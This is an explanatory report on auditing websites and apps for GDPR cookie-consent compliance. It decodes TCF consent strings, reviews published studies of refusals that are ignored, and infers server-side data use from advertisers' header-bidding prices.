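| CL | CMP number | 139 |
| AAA | CMP version and banner screen | 0 and 0 |
| EN | Language | English |
| B6 | Version of the vendor list | 122 |
| -AAA | Purposes allowed | 1 to 5 |
| AizAAA | Companies allowed | All those numbered up to 556 |

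The letters C and L stand for 2 and 11, so the CMP number is 2 × 64 + 11 = 139. In the field for purposes, the hyphen stands for 62, which is 111110 in binary. Read from the left, each digit represents one purpose, so the string records consent to purposes 1 to 5.

The auditor compares the request with the affirmative-act rule. The string grants consent, but the log contains no click. If the string was created during the visit, it can't be left over from an earlier one, and the request contradicts the rule. An earlier creation time would suggest that an old string survived somewhere, perhaps in the shared cookie.

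Before blaming CMP 139, the auditor should call `__cmp` on the same visit and check whether it returns the same string, because Matte and colleagues found that strings in network requests did not always come from the CMP on the page. If `__cmp` returns a string that records no consent, some other company probably supplied the one in the request.

The same consent string would be a violation if the visitor had refused and proper if they had accepted, so judging it requires a record of what the visitor did. Matte and colleagues counted a refusal as ignored only if the string granted all five purposes, because some banners include purposes that the visitor can't refuse.

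Current strings, which begin with C for version 2, are harder to read. Consently's *The TC String Explained* lists separate 24-bit fields for consent and legitimate interest, and only the consent field matters for the rule about consent. That field starts partway through a character, so it can't be read by eye as in the example, but IAB supplies a free decoder. The sample string in the documentation of *GDPR::IAB::TCFv2*, another decoder, comes from CMP number 21 and grants consent to purposes 1, 3, 9 and 10.

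### How recordings fail

Most failures make the vendor look better than it is, because the auditor misses something and records an absence.

| Failure | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The crawler doesn't find the banner or click the right button | The status never becomes "useractioncomplete", or a screenshot still shows the banner | Query the CMP's status and inspect a sample of sites by hand |
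| The site treats the crawler differently from a person | A CAPTCHA appears, or a manual visit produces far more outside requests | Repeat some visits by hand from a home connection |
| A second process sends data without using the proxy | The device's network log lists connections that are missing from the proxy's log | Record all the device's connections and match each to a process |
| The data is encoded or compressed | Requests have large bodies, but searches for the canary find nothing | Decode the bodies and search for other forms of the canary |

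When a crawler finds no banner, the auditor can check that result with the TCF function's "ping" command. Sourcepoint's *API Reference* shows that the command returns whether the CMP has loaded and whether the banner is visible. If both are true, the crawler has missed the banner.

Grib and colleagues manually checked a random sample of 50 sites where their crawler had failed to refuse consent. Of these, 23 had no banner, seven were in languages the crawler didn't support, six required the visitor to set several switches, five were no longer active, two offered no way to refuse, and one required payment. On the other six, the crawler had missed the button. Overall, it refused consent on about 28% of the sites it loaded and accepted on about 44%. Results for visits after refusal therefore come disproportionately from sites where refusing is easy, which may also be the sites whose operators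 take more care over consent.

Different treatment of crawlers is harder to detect, because a site that hides its advertising scripts from a crawler looks much like a site that has none. Tang and colleagues used software that imitates an ordinary visitor's browser. Morel and colleagues could not download 585 of the 5,067 apps on their list, most often because the app store had detected the emulated phone.

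Manual checks can fail too. Tang and colleagues repeated some of their crawler's visits by hand and reproduced between 87% and 92% of the violating cookies, depending on the type of violation. They think the rest were probably real but did not reappear because the pages they happened to open by hand had not loaded the same embedded content, such as a YouTube video. Matte and colleagues had a second person repeat some of their refusal tests without knowing which sites had failed the first time. If the two testers disagreed, the researchers kept the result with fewer violations and retested all the sites that used the same CMP.

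## Comparing the record with the declaration: results from consent platforms

An auditor with a reliable recording can compare what the visitor clicked with the stored consent and with the site's later behaviour. Published audits have found far more failures in the site's behaviour than in the stored consent.

### Whether the stored consent matches the click

Matte and colleagues started in September 2019 with a list of 28,257 popular websites, mostly from European country domains. They skipped 3,633 whose operators did not want automated visits and could not reach another 1,675. Of the 22,949 they visited, 1,426 (6.2%) had a banner that used the TCF. On 141 of these (9.9%), the browser held a positive consent string before anyone had clicked, and on 111 of those 141 sites the string allowed all five purposes.

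The researchers had to test refusals by hand, so they chose 560 of the TCF sites in languages they could read. Of these, 38 offered no way to refuse and 14 had a broken or missing banner, which left 508. On 27 of the 508 (5.3%), the consent string still recorded consent to all five purposes after a refusal. The paper's introduction gives this result as 27 of 560, but that total includes the 52 sites where the researchers could not test a refusal.

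The 5.3% also depends on the researchers' cautious decision to count only strings that granted everything. Another 34 sites stored consent for one to four purposes after a refusal, and counting them would raise the rate to 12%.

Kancherla and colleagues ran similar tests in 2024 and found fewer failures. Among sites that used the TCF, the CMP reported positive consent when the visitor arrived on 1 of 163 sites, and after a refusal on 3 of 150. The failure rate after a refusal was slightly higher on sites that used OneTrust's own format, at 10 of 164. The samples are too different to measure a trend, because the 2019 list took the leading sites of each country and the later one came from the world's top 5,000. In both years, most CMPs recorded a refusal correctly.

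Withdrawal failed more often. On 17 of 136 TCF sites, the CMP still reported consent after the visitor had given and then withdrawn it, and on 15 of these the consent string had not changed. Some sites also kept two conflicting records. On freep.com, the CMP's function correctly reported the withdrawal while the stored cookie still recorded consent, so two scripts on the same page could have received different consent information.

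In phone apps, the stored choices mostly followed the framework's rules too. Since 2023 the TCF has barred companies from relying on legitimate interest to build advertising profiles or personalise content, and Morel and colleagues found no violation of that rule in the records of 576 apps. But they found 15 apps that stored a choice only if the user accepted everything, so anyone who refused saw the banner again at every launch.

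### Whether tracking stops after a refusal

The same apps did much worse when the researchers looked at their traffic. Of the 550 apps with a stored choice that Morel and colleagues could analyse, 364 (66.2%) sent the phone's advertising ID to outside companies after the user had refused everything. The advertising ID is a code unique to each Android device, which companies use to recognise the device across apps. The total was almost the same after the user had accepted everything, at 367 apps (66.7%).

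In the second stage of the test, 284 of the 513 apps (55%) sent the ID while the banner was still open. In the 20 seconds after the user answered, 145 apps sent it if the answer was no and 217 if it was yes. Counting apps that sent it at either point narrows the gap, with totals of 330 for no and 347 for yes.

Websites also continue to track many visitors who refuse. In October 2024, Tang and colleagues searched the world's 20,000 most popular sites for English-language pages with a banner from the CMPs that their tool supports. They found 1,793 and could analyse 1,312, which they visited from eight locations. After the tool rejected everything the banner allowed, 86% of sites visited from Ireland still sent at least one rejected cookie to a server. The rate ranged from 81% in Australia to 88% in California. The cookies most often sent despite being rejected came from Google Analytics and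 Meta.

Undeclared cookies, which are missing from the banner's list, appeared on 90% to 94% of sites. Contradictory categories were rare, at 2.5% to 3.7%. Counting all three types, the share of sites with at least one violation ranged across the eight locations from 96.18% in Ireland to 97.72% in Michigan.

Earlier crawls of European sites had found similar problems. According to Tang and colleagues, Bollinger and colleagues (2022) detected at least one violation on 94.7% of about 30,000 sites, with undeclared cookies on 82.5% and ignored refusals on 21.3%. Bouhoula and colleagues (2024) crawled about 97,000 sites and estimated that 65.4% probably collected data despite a refusal. Tang and colleagues interpret their higher total as a sign that violations are increasing, but they acknowledge that crawling each site ten times would also catch more violations. A difference of two or three percentage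 points between studies with different tools and samples is weak evidence of a change.

Refusing consent led to less tracking than accepting it, but more than ignoring the banner. On the 508 sites where Matte and colleagues could refuse, the average page made 22.5 requests to known tracking companies before any choice, 28.8 after refusal and 39.6 after acceptance. The researchers suspect that some scripts wait for the CMP's function to become available and then run regardless of the visitor's choice.

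Withdrawing consent often leaves the old cookies in place. Kancherla and colleagues examined 120 of the world's most popular sites where visitors could withdraw consent through the site itself. Advertising or analytics cookies remained in the browser on 69 of them (57.5%), and most sites had as many of these cookies after withdrawal as after acceptance.

Outside companies may not learn of the withdrawal either. On 101 of 136 TCF sites, at least one company that had received the positive consent string in a web request did not receive the updated one, and 45 of those sites updated none of the companies they had informed. These figures may be too high, because sites can also notify companies directly between servers, which the researchers could not record. Still, on 68 of the 101 sites, companies that had received no visible update later set cookies.

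### Why the rates run from 54% to 98%

Matte and colleagues found at least one suspected violation on 304 of their 560 sites, or 54%. The other audits report higher figures, but they count different things.

| Audit | What counts as a failure | Number tested | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matte and colleagues, 2019 data | Consent stored before a choice or after a refusal, no way to refuse, or options selected in advance | 560 sites | 54% |
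| Kancherla and colleagues, 2024 data | Advertising or analytics cookies still in the browser after withdrawal | 120 sites | 57.5% |
| Morel and colleagues, 2025 data | Advertising ID sent after a refusal | 550 apps | 66.2% |
| Tang and colleagues, 2024 data | A rejected cookie sent, an undeclared cookie sent, or a cookie in contradictory categories | 1,312 sites | 96–98% |

The 54% mostly measures banner design. Of the 304 failing sites, 236 had pre-selected options, so at most 68 failed only on other grounds. Tang and colleagues don't count pre-selected options, so a site with every box ticked in advance would pass their test if it listed its cookies properly and honoured a refusal, though it would fail the 2019 test even if no tracking followed.

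The 96% to 98% figure depends heavily on undeclared cookies, which ConsentChk, the tool that Tang and colleagues built, counts separately from ignored refusals. If a site sends ten advertising cookies after a refusal and has declared none of them, the tool records ten undeclared cookies and no ignored refusals. If the site then declares all ten and changes nothing else, the tool records ten ignored refusals and no undeclared cookies, although the site tracks the visitor just as much as before. Tang and colleagues saw signs of this shift in their results, where sites visited from the EU and UK had fewer undeclared cookies but a larger share of ignored refusals.

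Some undeclared cookies may also be harmless. The researchers tried to exclude these by counting only cookies that seemed to hold personal information, such as a location, an internet address or a long random identifier. About three quarters of all cookies met that test. But a site may use a random identifier to keep a visitor logged in, so a cookie that meets the test isn't necessarily a tracker.

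Audits also differ on whether the browser must send a cookie for it to count as a violation. If a site blocks an advertising script after a user withdraws consent but leaves the script's old cookie on the device, it fails the test used by Kancherla and colleagues. It would pass ConsentChk, which counts only cookies that the browser sends.

Finally, the site-level rate counts a site with one violating cookie the same as a site with fifty, and Tang and colleagues combined the violations from all ten crawls. Both raise the rate, but they don't explain the whole result. On visits from Ireland, 47% of the cookies with personal information were undeclared, and 43% of cookies were present despite a refusal.

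The most relevant figures for how often a refusal fails are the 86% of sites that sent a rejected cookie from Ireland and the 66% of apps that sent the advertising ID. Both come from limited populations, since the websites all used OneTrust, its CookiePro brand or Cookiebot, and the apps all used the TCF.

### How often the tools are wrong

An audit tool can raise false alarms and miss real violations. Researchers measure its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, and its recall, the share of real violations that it finds.

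Tang and colleagues manually checked only sites that the tool had flagged, and reproduced about nine in ten of the violating cookies. This measures the tool's precision but not how many violations it missed.

*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool built by Bouhoula and colleagues has 91.5% precision and 65.2% recall when it looks for banners without a "reject" button. If 100 banners lacked the button, the tool would find about 65 of them and wrongly flag about six others. It would report about 71 cases instead of 100, even though most of the banners it flagged would lack the button.

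Dimova and colleagues ran an extended version of this tool on archived copies of 11,364 websites, which added another source of error. In a manual check of 500 sites, their method captured 53.2% of the banners that people found. They treat their rates as lower bounds and rely on the trend over time, which is reasonable if the tool misses similar kinds of banner each year.

The app study probably undercounts too. Morel and colleagues searched the traffic for identifiers in their original form, so they would have missed any that an app had hashed or encoded. They also left each app idle after answering the banner, and many apps may send more data once someone uses them.

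The withdrawal study could overcount or undercount noncompliant sites because Kancherla and colleagues used an automatic classifier called CookieBlock to decide which cookies served advertising or analytics. If it mislabels a necessary cookie, a compliant site appears to fail, and if it mislabels an advertising cookie, a failing site appears to comply.

### The site owner, the CMP or the receiving company

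When a visitor refuses consent but their data is shared anyway, at least three parties are usually involved. The publisher chose and configured the banner, the CMP supplied it, and an advertising company received the data.

A site's CMP seems to affect whether consent is stored before the user makes a choice. In the 560-site sample, Matte and colleagues found this fault on 37 of 50 sites that used OneTrust, but on only 6 of 174 that used Quantcast. OneTrust's default settings or advice to customers may explain part of that gap. But the other 13 OneTrust sites did not have the fault, so publishers' own settings probably mattered too. The researchers argue that a CMP that advertises a legally compliant product can't pass all the blame to its customers.

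Publishers can easily make mistakes when following CMPs' instructions. Tang and colleagues read the documentation of OneTrust and Cookiebot and found that a publisher has to load the CMP's script before any other and label each tracking script with its category. The CMP can't block a script that the publisher forgot to label. Tang and colleagues attribute most ignored refusals to such errors. They attribute most undeclared cookies to CMP scanners that miss some content, such as an embedded video, and to publishers who don't add the missing cookies by hand.

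This explanation is plausible, but it rests on the documentation and on manual inspection of some sites. On scientificamerican.com, for example, Google Analytics kept running after the researchers rejected it. A stronger test would be to install the CMP correctly on a blank site, add a labelled tracking script, and check whether refusing consent blocks it.

Responsibility is harder to assign in phone apps, where one company can have several roles. Google supplied the banner in 517 of the 576 apps that Morel and colleagues studied. It also makes Android, runs the app store, and was among the five most common recipients of the advertising ID. About 62% of the apps with Google's banner sent the ID without consent, so the banner alone doesn't determine whether an app does this. However, Google's developer documentation suggests setting the default consent state to "true", and developers often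 keep defaults.

Morel and colleagues also compared developers and found that, in the first stage of the test, 238 had only apps that sent the ID without consent, 131 had no such apps, and 12 had some of each. This is weaker evidence that the developer decides the outcome than it looks, because the sample had only about 550 apps from these 381 developers. At least roughly half of the developers must have had a single app, and a developer with one app can't have a mixed record.

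Dimova and colleagues attribute recent improvements to site owners. In their sample, the share of sites that complied by offering a "reject all" button rose from 2.94% in 2018 to 30.66% in 2024. Cookiebot's banners had a reject button on 55% of pages, compared with 13% for Cookies Consent, another widely used CMP. If CMPs had driven the change, their banners should have become more alike. The paper recommends more regulatory oversight of CMPs, and one of its authors works for the French data protection regulator, CNIL.

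### A test of the companies that receive the refusal

Unlike these comparisons, a test described in Adalytics' *Are ad tech vendors in Europe ignoring user consent signals?* isolates the advertising company that receives the consent signal. The evidence is from late 2021. Adalytics sells advertising measurement, so it may benefit when advertisers distrust their other suppliers.

The tester opens a site in a new browser profile and, in the banner's detailed settings, allows only basic, non-personalised advertising from one or two named companies, such as Google. The tester switches off every other company and purpose, including other claims of legitimate interest, then decodes the stored consent string to check that it records exactly those choices. The tester examines the traffic only after this check.

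Suppose the browser sends that string to a company the string excludes, and the company's server responds by setting an identifying cookie. A faulty banner or wrong string can't explain the cookie, because the CMP recorded the choice correctly and the request included it. The partial choice also leaves some advertising running, so the auditor may have more traffic to examine than after a complete refusal.

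Some servers behaved as they should. A browser asked AppNexus, an American advertising company, to match a visitor's identifier with another company's, and the request carried a consent string that showed no consent. AppNexus's server returned an error stating that the request had "failed due to privacy signals".

Other companies did not follow the choice recorded in the consent string. On lemonde.fr, a tester refused everything, and the browser sent the correct string to ID5, a London company that supplies identifiers for advertising. ID5's server still set a three-month cookie and redirected the browser to exchange identifiers with a French advertising company. On lexpress.fr, a tester allowed only basic advertising from Google. The American company TripleLift received the string, which excluded it, and still returned a fashion advertisement containing tracking pixels from several companies.

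On wsj.com, Adalytics found that companies stored identifiers after the tester's choice, but it found no case in which a company had clearly received the consent string and then set a tracking cookie. It therefore did not conclude that any company there had ignored the string.

The hand tests covered few sites, so they show that some companies failed to act on a refusal, but not how often. The tests also rely on the assumption that basic advertising needs no cookies or tracking pixels, which Adalytics admits may be wrong. A company that sets a cookie might still discard the data on its own server.

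In a larger crawl, Adalytics examined a simpler signal, a flag that tells advertising companies whether EU data protection law applies to the visitor. It visited 48,698 sites from German and Finnish IP addresses and found the flag in advertising requests on 35,389. On 28,941 of these (82%), at least one request had the flag wrongly set to "no". The crawl data don't show who set it, but the companies receiving the requests could have checked the visitor's location from the IP address.

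The evidence from these studies suggests the following rough guide to attribution.

| What the auditor records | Most likely source of the fault | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The CMP stores consent before a click on a blank site with default settings | The CMP | Whether other versions of its script do the same |
| The CMP does this only on some customers' sites | The publisher's settings or an altered script | Whether the script matches the CMP's original |
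| The string records a refusal, but a tracking script runs | The publisher, if it did not label the script | Whether the CMP blocks a correctly labelled script |
| A request carries a refusal, and the recipient sets an identifying cookie | The receiving company | Whether the cookie has a purpose that needs no consent |
| A request carries a different string from the CMP's | The company whose script started the request | The script's origin and the CMP number in the string |

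The last case occurs in practice. On 48 sites, Matte and colleagues found a CMP number in a request that differed from the number of the CMP on the page. On 11 of these sites, the number in the request was 0, 1 or 4095, none of which belonged to a registered CMP.

### IAB Europe's own audits

IAB Europe also checks the companies in its framework. It published *Vendor Compliance in the TCF* (2022) in reply to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group that had criticised the association's inability to audit what more than 1,000 companies do with personal data.

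IAB Europe answered that it had been monitoring advertising companies since August 2021. Its programme uses crawlers and manual tests to examine cookies and all web requests and responses, and to find companies that collect or pass on data against a visitor's wishes. It also argued that nobody can guarantee complete compliance, and that regulators can't continuously audit all data processing either.

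This answers only part of the criticism. The programme concentrated on what happens on the visitor's device, while the Council's objection also covered what companies do with the data afterwards. Adalytics acknowledges the same limitation. IAB Europe's stronger argument is that its open format makes outside audits possible. Matte and colleagues could compare clicks with stored consent on hundreds of sites because every CMP wrote the string in the same way.

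IAB Europe's *TCF Compliance Report* (2024) gives the results of a year's enforcement. The association opened 40 procedures against consent management platforms (CMPs) and resolved them all without a suspension. It opened 269 against advertising and measurement companies and temporarily suspended 23. At the end of the year, 177 CMPs and 885 advertising and measurement companies belonged to the framework. The framework's penalties are contractual, and a CMP caught tampering with consent strings faces permanent suspension only at the fourth breach within twelve months.

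Its auditors found some of the same defects as its critics. In half of their CMP audits, the first screen of the banner did not properly tell visitors that they could withdraw consent and how. In 42%, withdrawing consent was harder than giving it, usually because the reopened banner had no "reject all" button. Kancherla and colleagues found that visitors to 33 of 158 popular sites needed at least two steps to reach the withdrawal option.

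The number of enforcement procedures isn't directly comparable with the academic violation rates, because one procedure can concern a company whose code runs on thousands of sites. But the report does state clearly that advertising companies must not set any cookie when a visitor has refused or withdrawn consent. An auditor can use that rule to judge an observation like the one on lemonde.fr without first settling what the law requires.

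### Violations of a specification and of the law

A site that doesn't do what its banner says may not be breaking the law. Michigan, where Tang and colleagues found the highest violation rate, had no general privacy law requiring consent for cookies. A site there could mislead visitors about its cookies without breaking a consent rule, although other laws, such as those against deceptive business practices, might apply.

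A banner can also match its specification and still be unlawful. If a visitor accepts boxes that the publisher ticked in advance, the consent string can record those choices accurately, but the consent is invalid under EU law.

For some practices, the legal standard remains unclear. Kancherla and colleagues argue that a website must tell outside companies when a visitor withdraws consent, but they note that regulators have not specified how. The 101 sites they counted would therefore be only possible violators even if the researchers had been able to observe every notification.

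The advertising ID is a clearer case. Morel and colleagues note that IAB Europe classes such identifiers as personal data, that CNIL requires consent for access to them, and that Google, through its advertising service, tells app publishers to obtain this consent from European users. An app that sends the ID after a refusal conflicts with all three positions. The researchers still call their findings potential violations, because a court or regulator would have to examine each app.

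Regulators have also acted on evidence that needs no traffic recording. In December 2021, CNIL sanctioned Google and Meta because their banners had no "reject" button on the same screen as the "accept" button, which an investigator can document with a screenshot. According to Dimova and colleagues, Google then changed its banner across the EU. The Belgian regulator's 2022 decision against the TCF, which Morel and colleagues summarise, concerned the framework's own rules, including its use of legitimate interest for targeted advertising.

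Matte and colleagues published their crawler and a browser extension that displays the consent a CMP has stored, so that regulators can repeat the test themselves. The extension worked directly on 79% of TCF sites. IAB Europe has also encouraged regulators to use the TCF's open format for audits.

Companies have less reason to respond to a researcher than to a regulator. Kancherla and colleagues contacted 23 companies about possible violations on their sites. Three expressed interest in improving how visitors withdraw consent, six sent automated replies, and 14 had not answered after a reminder.

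To build a legal case from a recording, an investigator has to show what each cookie or identifier was for, because EU law exempts those that a service strictly needs. A regulator can require the company to explain the purpose, but a researcher usually has to infer it from the cookie's name, its value and the company's documentation.

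## Inferring use on the server from advertisers' bids

On lemonde.fr, the identifier company ID5 set a cookie even after receiving a refusal. The recording could not show whether ID5 then used the visitor's data, because companies do that on their own servers. Advertisers often bid more to reach a visitor whose interests they know, so an auditor can sometimes infer use from their bids. If bids rise after the auditor reveals an interest, someone has probably used that information.

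### Bids that pass through the browser

The test relies on header bidding, an advertising auction that runs in the visitor's browser. *No More Chasing Waterfalls* (Pachilakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2019) describes the steps. As the page loads, a script in its header asks several advertising companies for bids at the same time, and the requests can include the visitor's cookies and interests. Each company replies to the browser with a price. The script forwards the replies to the publisher's ad server, which checks them against a minimum price and may look for better offers elsewhere. The browser then displays the winning advertisement.

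Advertisers' bids arrive on the auditor's machine, so the auditor can read them. The most widely used script for requesting bids, prebid.js, has a function that lists them. Each bid is a price per thousand views of an ad.

### Sixteen interests and two choices

Liu, Iqbal and Saxena (2022) used these bids in *Opted Out, Yet Tracked* to test whether advertisers respect a refusal. They built 16 browser profiles, or personas, each by visiting the 50 most popular sites in one category, such as health, games or shopping, so that trackers on those sites could learn that profile's interest. A seventeenth profile stayed empty as a control. They ran one set of 17 in Frankfurt, under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and another in Northern California, under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA).

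To collect bids, the researchers needed sites that used both prebid.js and a banner from Didomi, Quantcast, OneTrust or Cookiebot. They found 352 that did so in both locations. Each profile visited each site nine times, once to opt out and eight times to collect bids. The researchers also collected bids after opting in, to see what advertisers would offer with permission.

A high bid on a user who has refused is weaker evidence of a violation under the CCPA than under the GDPR. Liu and colleagues read the GDPR as requiring consent before a company processes the data. The CCPA lets companies collect data and gives consumers a right to stop its sale or sharing, so an advertiser that bids high on a Californian who has opted out may be using data it collected itself.

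For each persona, the researchers used the Mann-Whitney U test to compare the bids after opting out with those after opting in. The test ranks all the bids together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. It suits auction prices because a single enormous bid could double an average but counts only as the top rank in this test.

If the choice made no difference and the 16 tests were independent, the probability of getting at least one p-value below 0.05 by chance would be 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. Liu and colleagues therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which here means multiplying each p-value by 16 before comparing it with 0.05. This is why their tables contain values such as 7.93, even though a probability can't exceed 1. They also reported effect sizes, treating values below 0.3 as small and those above 0.5 as large.

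Counts in the table below are out of 16 personas, except where some received no bids after opting out. The last column gives the average number of times per persona that advertising companies exchanged identifiers through the browser.

| CMP (number of sites) | Law | Bids differ significantly between opting out and opting in | Effect sizes of those differences | Average bid above the control's after opting out | Cookie syncs after opting out / in |
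|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookiebot (12) | GDPR | 0 | – | 16 | 1 / 27 |
| Cookiebot (12) | CCPA | 0 | – | 15 | 11 / 11 |
| Didomi (192) | GDPR | 0 of 10 | – | 3 of 10 | 3 / 223 |
| Didomi (192) | CCPA | 16 | 0.15–0.37 | 7 | 42 / 170 |
| OneTrust (71) | GDPR | 1 of 15 | 0.81 | 6 of 15 | 14 / 27 |
| OneTrust (71) | CCPA | 8 | 0.23–0.50 | 14 | 96 / 81 |
| Quantcast (77) | GDPR | 5 | 0.11–0.14 | 16 | 45 / 169 |
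| Quantcast (77) | CCPA | 2 | 0.11–0.12 | 16 | 130 / 174 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that advertisers mostly keep using and sharing data after users refuse consent, and that whether users consent usually makes no difference. They describe Didomi under the CCPA as a partial exception, because bidding there changed significantly for every persona.

The direction of the changes makes that exception doubtful. If advertisers obeyed a refusal, they should bid less afterwards. The study found 32 significant differences overall. The average bid after opting out was higher in 22 of them, lower in six, and the same to two decimal places in four. It was higher in all eight of OneTrust's significant differences in California. The test compares ranks, so the averages don't establish the direction in every case, but they provide little evidence that refusing lowered the bids.

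One possible explanation is that companies that respect a refusal stop bidding, which leaves the higher bidders. Prices may also have changed if the two sets of visits took place at different times. Under Didomi in California, even bids for the empty control profile changed significantly, with an effect size of 0.33. That profile had no interests to exploit, so either the choice affected the auctions in some other way or something else changed between the visits.

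### What similar bids can mean

Similar bids after opting in and opting out could mean that advertisers ignored the refusal. They could also mean that nobody used the interest in either case, or that the researchers had too few bids to detect a difference.

Didomi's results under the GDPR illustrate the last problem. After opting out, each persona received at most two bids, and six personas received none. After opting in, six large advertisers alone made between 234 and 741 bids per persona. Opting out had eliminated almost all bids, but the statistical test found no significant difference because it compared only the prices of the remaining bids. If one bid is compared with *n* others, the smallest p-value that an exact two-sided test can give is 2/(*n* + 1). After multiplication by 16, even this value would fall below 0.05 only if *n* were at least 640.

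The paper reports that the Science persona's average was 8.2 times the control's under Didomi and the GDPR, but this figure is based on a single bid. With OneTrust under the same law, the Shopping persona's average was 1.10, compared with 0.02 for the control, but the 1.10 also appears to come from one bid.

To tell whether advertisers used an interest, an auditor has to compare each persona with an empty profile that made the same choice.

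| After opting in | After opting out | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Persona's bids above the control's | Persona's bids above the control's | Advertisers used the interest despite the refusal |
| Above | Same | The refusal worked |
| Same | Same | The interest had no measurable effect, so the test can't judge the refusal |
| Same | Above | Something besides the choice probably differed |

Liu and colleagues compared personas with the control by looking at averages, and tested for significance only between opting out and opting in. Each location also had only one control profile, so if that profile happened to attract low bids, all 16 personas would look valuable.

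Cookiebot under the GDPR fits the first row of the table, because every persona's average bid exceeded the control's whether it opted in or out. But after opting out, the averages were 0.35 to 0.38, against 0.33 for the control. Each persona received about 100 bids, and in a related run the bids had a standard deviation of about 0.2, so chance could plausibly produce a gap of that size. Quantcast under the GDPR looks more like the last row. After opting in, 12 of the 16 personas averaged no more than the control, but after opting out, all 16 averaged more.

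The most convincing single result comes from the Health persona under Quantcast in California. Bids for it averaged 0.51 after opting out, three times the control's 0.17, and 0.38 after opting in, about twice the control's 0.18. The researchers also tried opting out before building the profiles, to exclude data that companies had collected earlier, and the Health persona again received about twice the control's average. This pattern suggests that advertisers used the persona's interest in health, though the researchers didn't test the difference for significance.

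The cookie syncs are firmer evidence of sharing because the researchers recorded them directly. Companies still exchanged identifiers after a refusal under every CMP, though much less often under Didomi and Cookiebot in Germany.

### Voice commands sent to Amazon

The same method can work for a cloud service whose traffic the auditor can't read. Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues applied it to Amazon's Echo speakers in *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (2022). The speakers send voice commands to Amazon's servers, where its assistant Alexa interprets them. The traffic was encrypted, so the researchers could see which servers a speaker contacted but not what it sent. Almost all of the 450 voice apps (which Amazon calls skills) they tested contacted Amazon.

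The researchers set up nine personas, each with its own speaker, Amazon account and internet address. For each persona, they installed the 50 most-reviewed skills in a category, such as fashion or pets, and had a computer speak the skills' sample commands. A tenth "vanilla" account had a speaker but no skills. They then logged browsers into these accounts and visited websites that used prebid.js, six times after installing the skills and 25 more times after the computer spoke the commands.

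Installing skills had no discernible effect on bids. After the spoken commands, six of the nine personas received significantly higher bids than the vanilla account, after a Holm-Bonferroni correction for the nine comparisons. The effect sizes for these six ranged from 0.32 to 0.43, on a scale where 0 means that neither account tends to receive higher bids and 1 means that every bid for the persona exceeds every bid for the vanilla account.

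The paper's most striking figure, bids up to 30 times the vanilla account's mean, comes from the Health & Fitness persona, which was not one of the six. A few advertisers bid very high on that persona, but its bids as a whole did not differ significantly from the vanilla account's.

The experiment's timing shows why a simultaneous control matters. The researchers collected the first bids just before Christmas 2021 and the rest from 28 December. The vanilla account's mean bid fell from 0.54 in the last three rounds before the spoken commands to 0.23 in the first three rounds afterwards. Comparing each persona with its own earlier bids would have suggested that talking to Alexa made most of them less valuable to advertisers.

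The advertisements themselves were harder to interpret. A dehumidifier advertisement appeared seven times, only for the Health & Fitness persona, which had used a skill about air quality. Advertisements for Amazon's Kindle appeared 14 times, only for the Religion & Spirituality persona, but they had no obvious connection to its skills.

Amazon's own records gave more direct evidence. Iqbal and colleagues requested the data that Amazon held on each account, and the file for the fashion persona listed "Fashion" and "Beauty & Personal Care" as advertising interests. A listed interest can confirm that Amazon drew an inference. The absence of interests is poor evidence that it drew none, because five of the six personas for which Amazon returned no interests had received significantly higher bids.

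Amazon disputed the study. MSPoweruser quotes its spokesperson Lauren Raemhild as saying that many of the conclusions rested on "inaccurate inferences or speculation", and that Amazon does not share Alexa requests with advertising networks. But Amazon confirmed that it uses customers' commands to select advertisements, according to IAPP's *Class-action lawsuit alleges Amazon's Alexa uses voice commands to send targeted ads* (2022). After the researchers released their findings, Amazon added this use to its public explanations of Alexa.

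These statements can all be true, because Amazon could let advertisers reach people with a certain interest without giving them the commands it inferred that interest from. The bids support the claim that someone used the interactions, but they don't show how the information reached the bidders. The study concerns records of which skills people used, and doesn't show that Amazon analysed the sound of their voices for advertising.

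### A measurable effect

Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, prove that detecting a website's use of data from the outside is a problem of causal inference. The auditor gives the service a piece of data in some runs, withholds it in others, and keeps everything else the same. If *D* is the data and *Y* is something the auditor can measure, such as a bid, the test looks for

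P(*Y* | *D* given) ≠ P(*Y* | *D* withheld).

A reliable difference shows that the data influenced *Y*, but finding no difference doesn't show that the company ignored the data, because it may have used the data in a way that leaves *Y* unchanged. A test of this kind can therefore detect hidden use only if that use changes something the auditor can measure, and changes it enough to stand out from ordinary variation given the number of runs the auditor can do.

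Advertising often meets the condition because companies use the data to decide what to pay. Some uses by hosted AI services may meet it too, since caching a prompt can speed up a later response and training can alter a model's output. Storing a prompt that is never read affects neither speed nor output. *Tracking Conversations* (2026), a study of web tracking on 20 popular AI chatbots, notes that advertising gives their providers reasons to collect and share user data. If conversations influence bids, an auditor could discuss a different interest in each account and compare the bids, much as in the Echo study.

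### Auctions and tags that move to servers

A company can hide bids from an auditor, without changing how it uses the data, by moving the auction to a server. In a server-side auction, the publisher's or an intermediary's server collects the bids and returns the result to the browser, so the losing bids and often the prices never reach the auditor's machine. Pachilakis and colleagues found in 2019 that 48% of header bidding worked this way, while 17.3% ran entirely in the browser and the rest combined the two. Liu and colleagues had to exclude server-side auctions, including those run by Google and Amazon, so their results may not represent the wider market. The auditor can still compare the advertisements that appear, but as the Kindle example shows, these are harder to interpret than prices.

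Server-side tagging hides an earlier step, the transfer of data to the tracking company. Normally, a site with Google Analytics makes the browser send a record of the visit to a Google address. With server-side tagging, the browser instead sends it to an address the publisher controls, such as a subdomain of the site, and a server there forwards it to Google. *SST-Guard* (Jazlan, Gamero-Garrido and colleagues, 2026) found this arrangement on 6,314 of the 150,000 most popular sites.

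Their tool recognises the format of the values that Google Analytics collects, even if the publisher has changed the address and the field names, so it can show that a site still gathers this data after a refusal. But the publisher's server could forward the data, remove parts of it or discard it, and the browser's traffic would look the same in each case. An auditor who searched only for requests to known tracking companies might find none and wrongly conclude that the refusal had worked.

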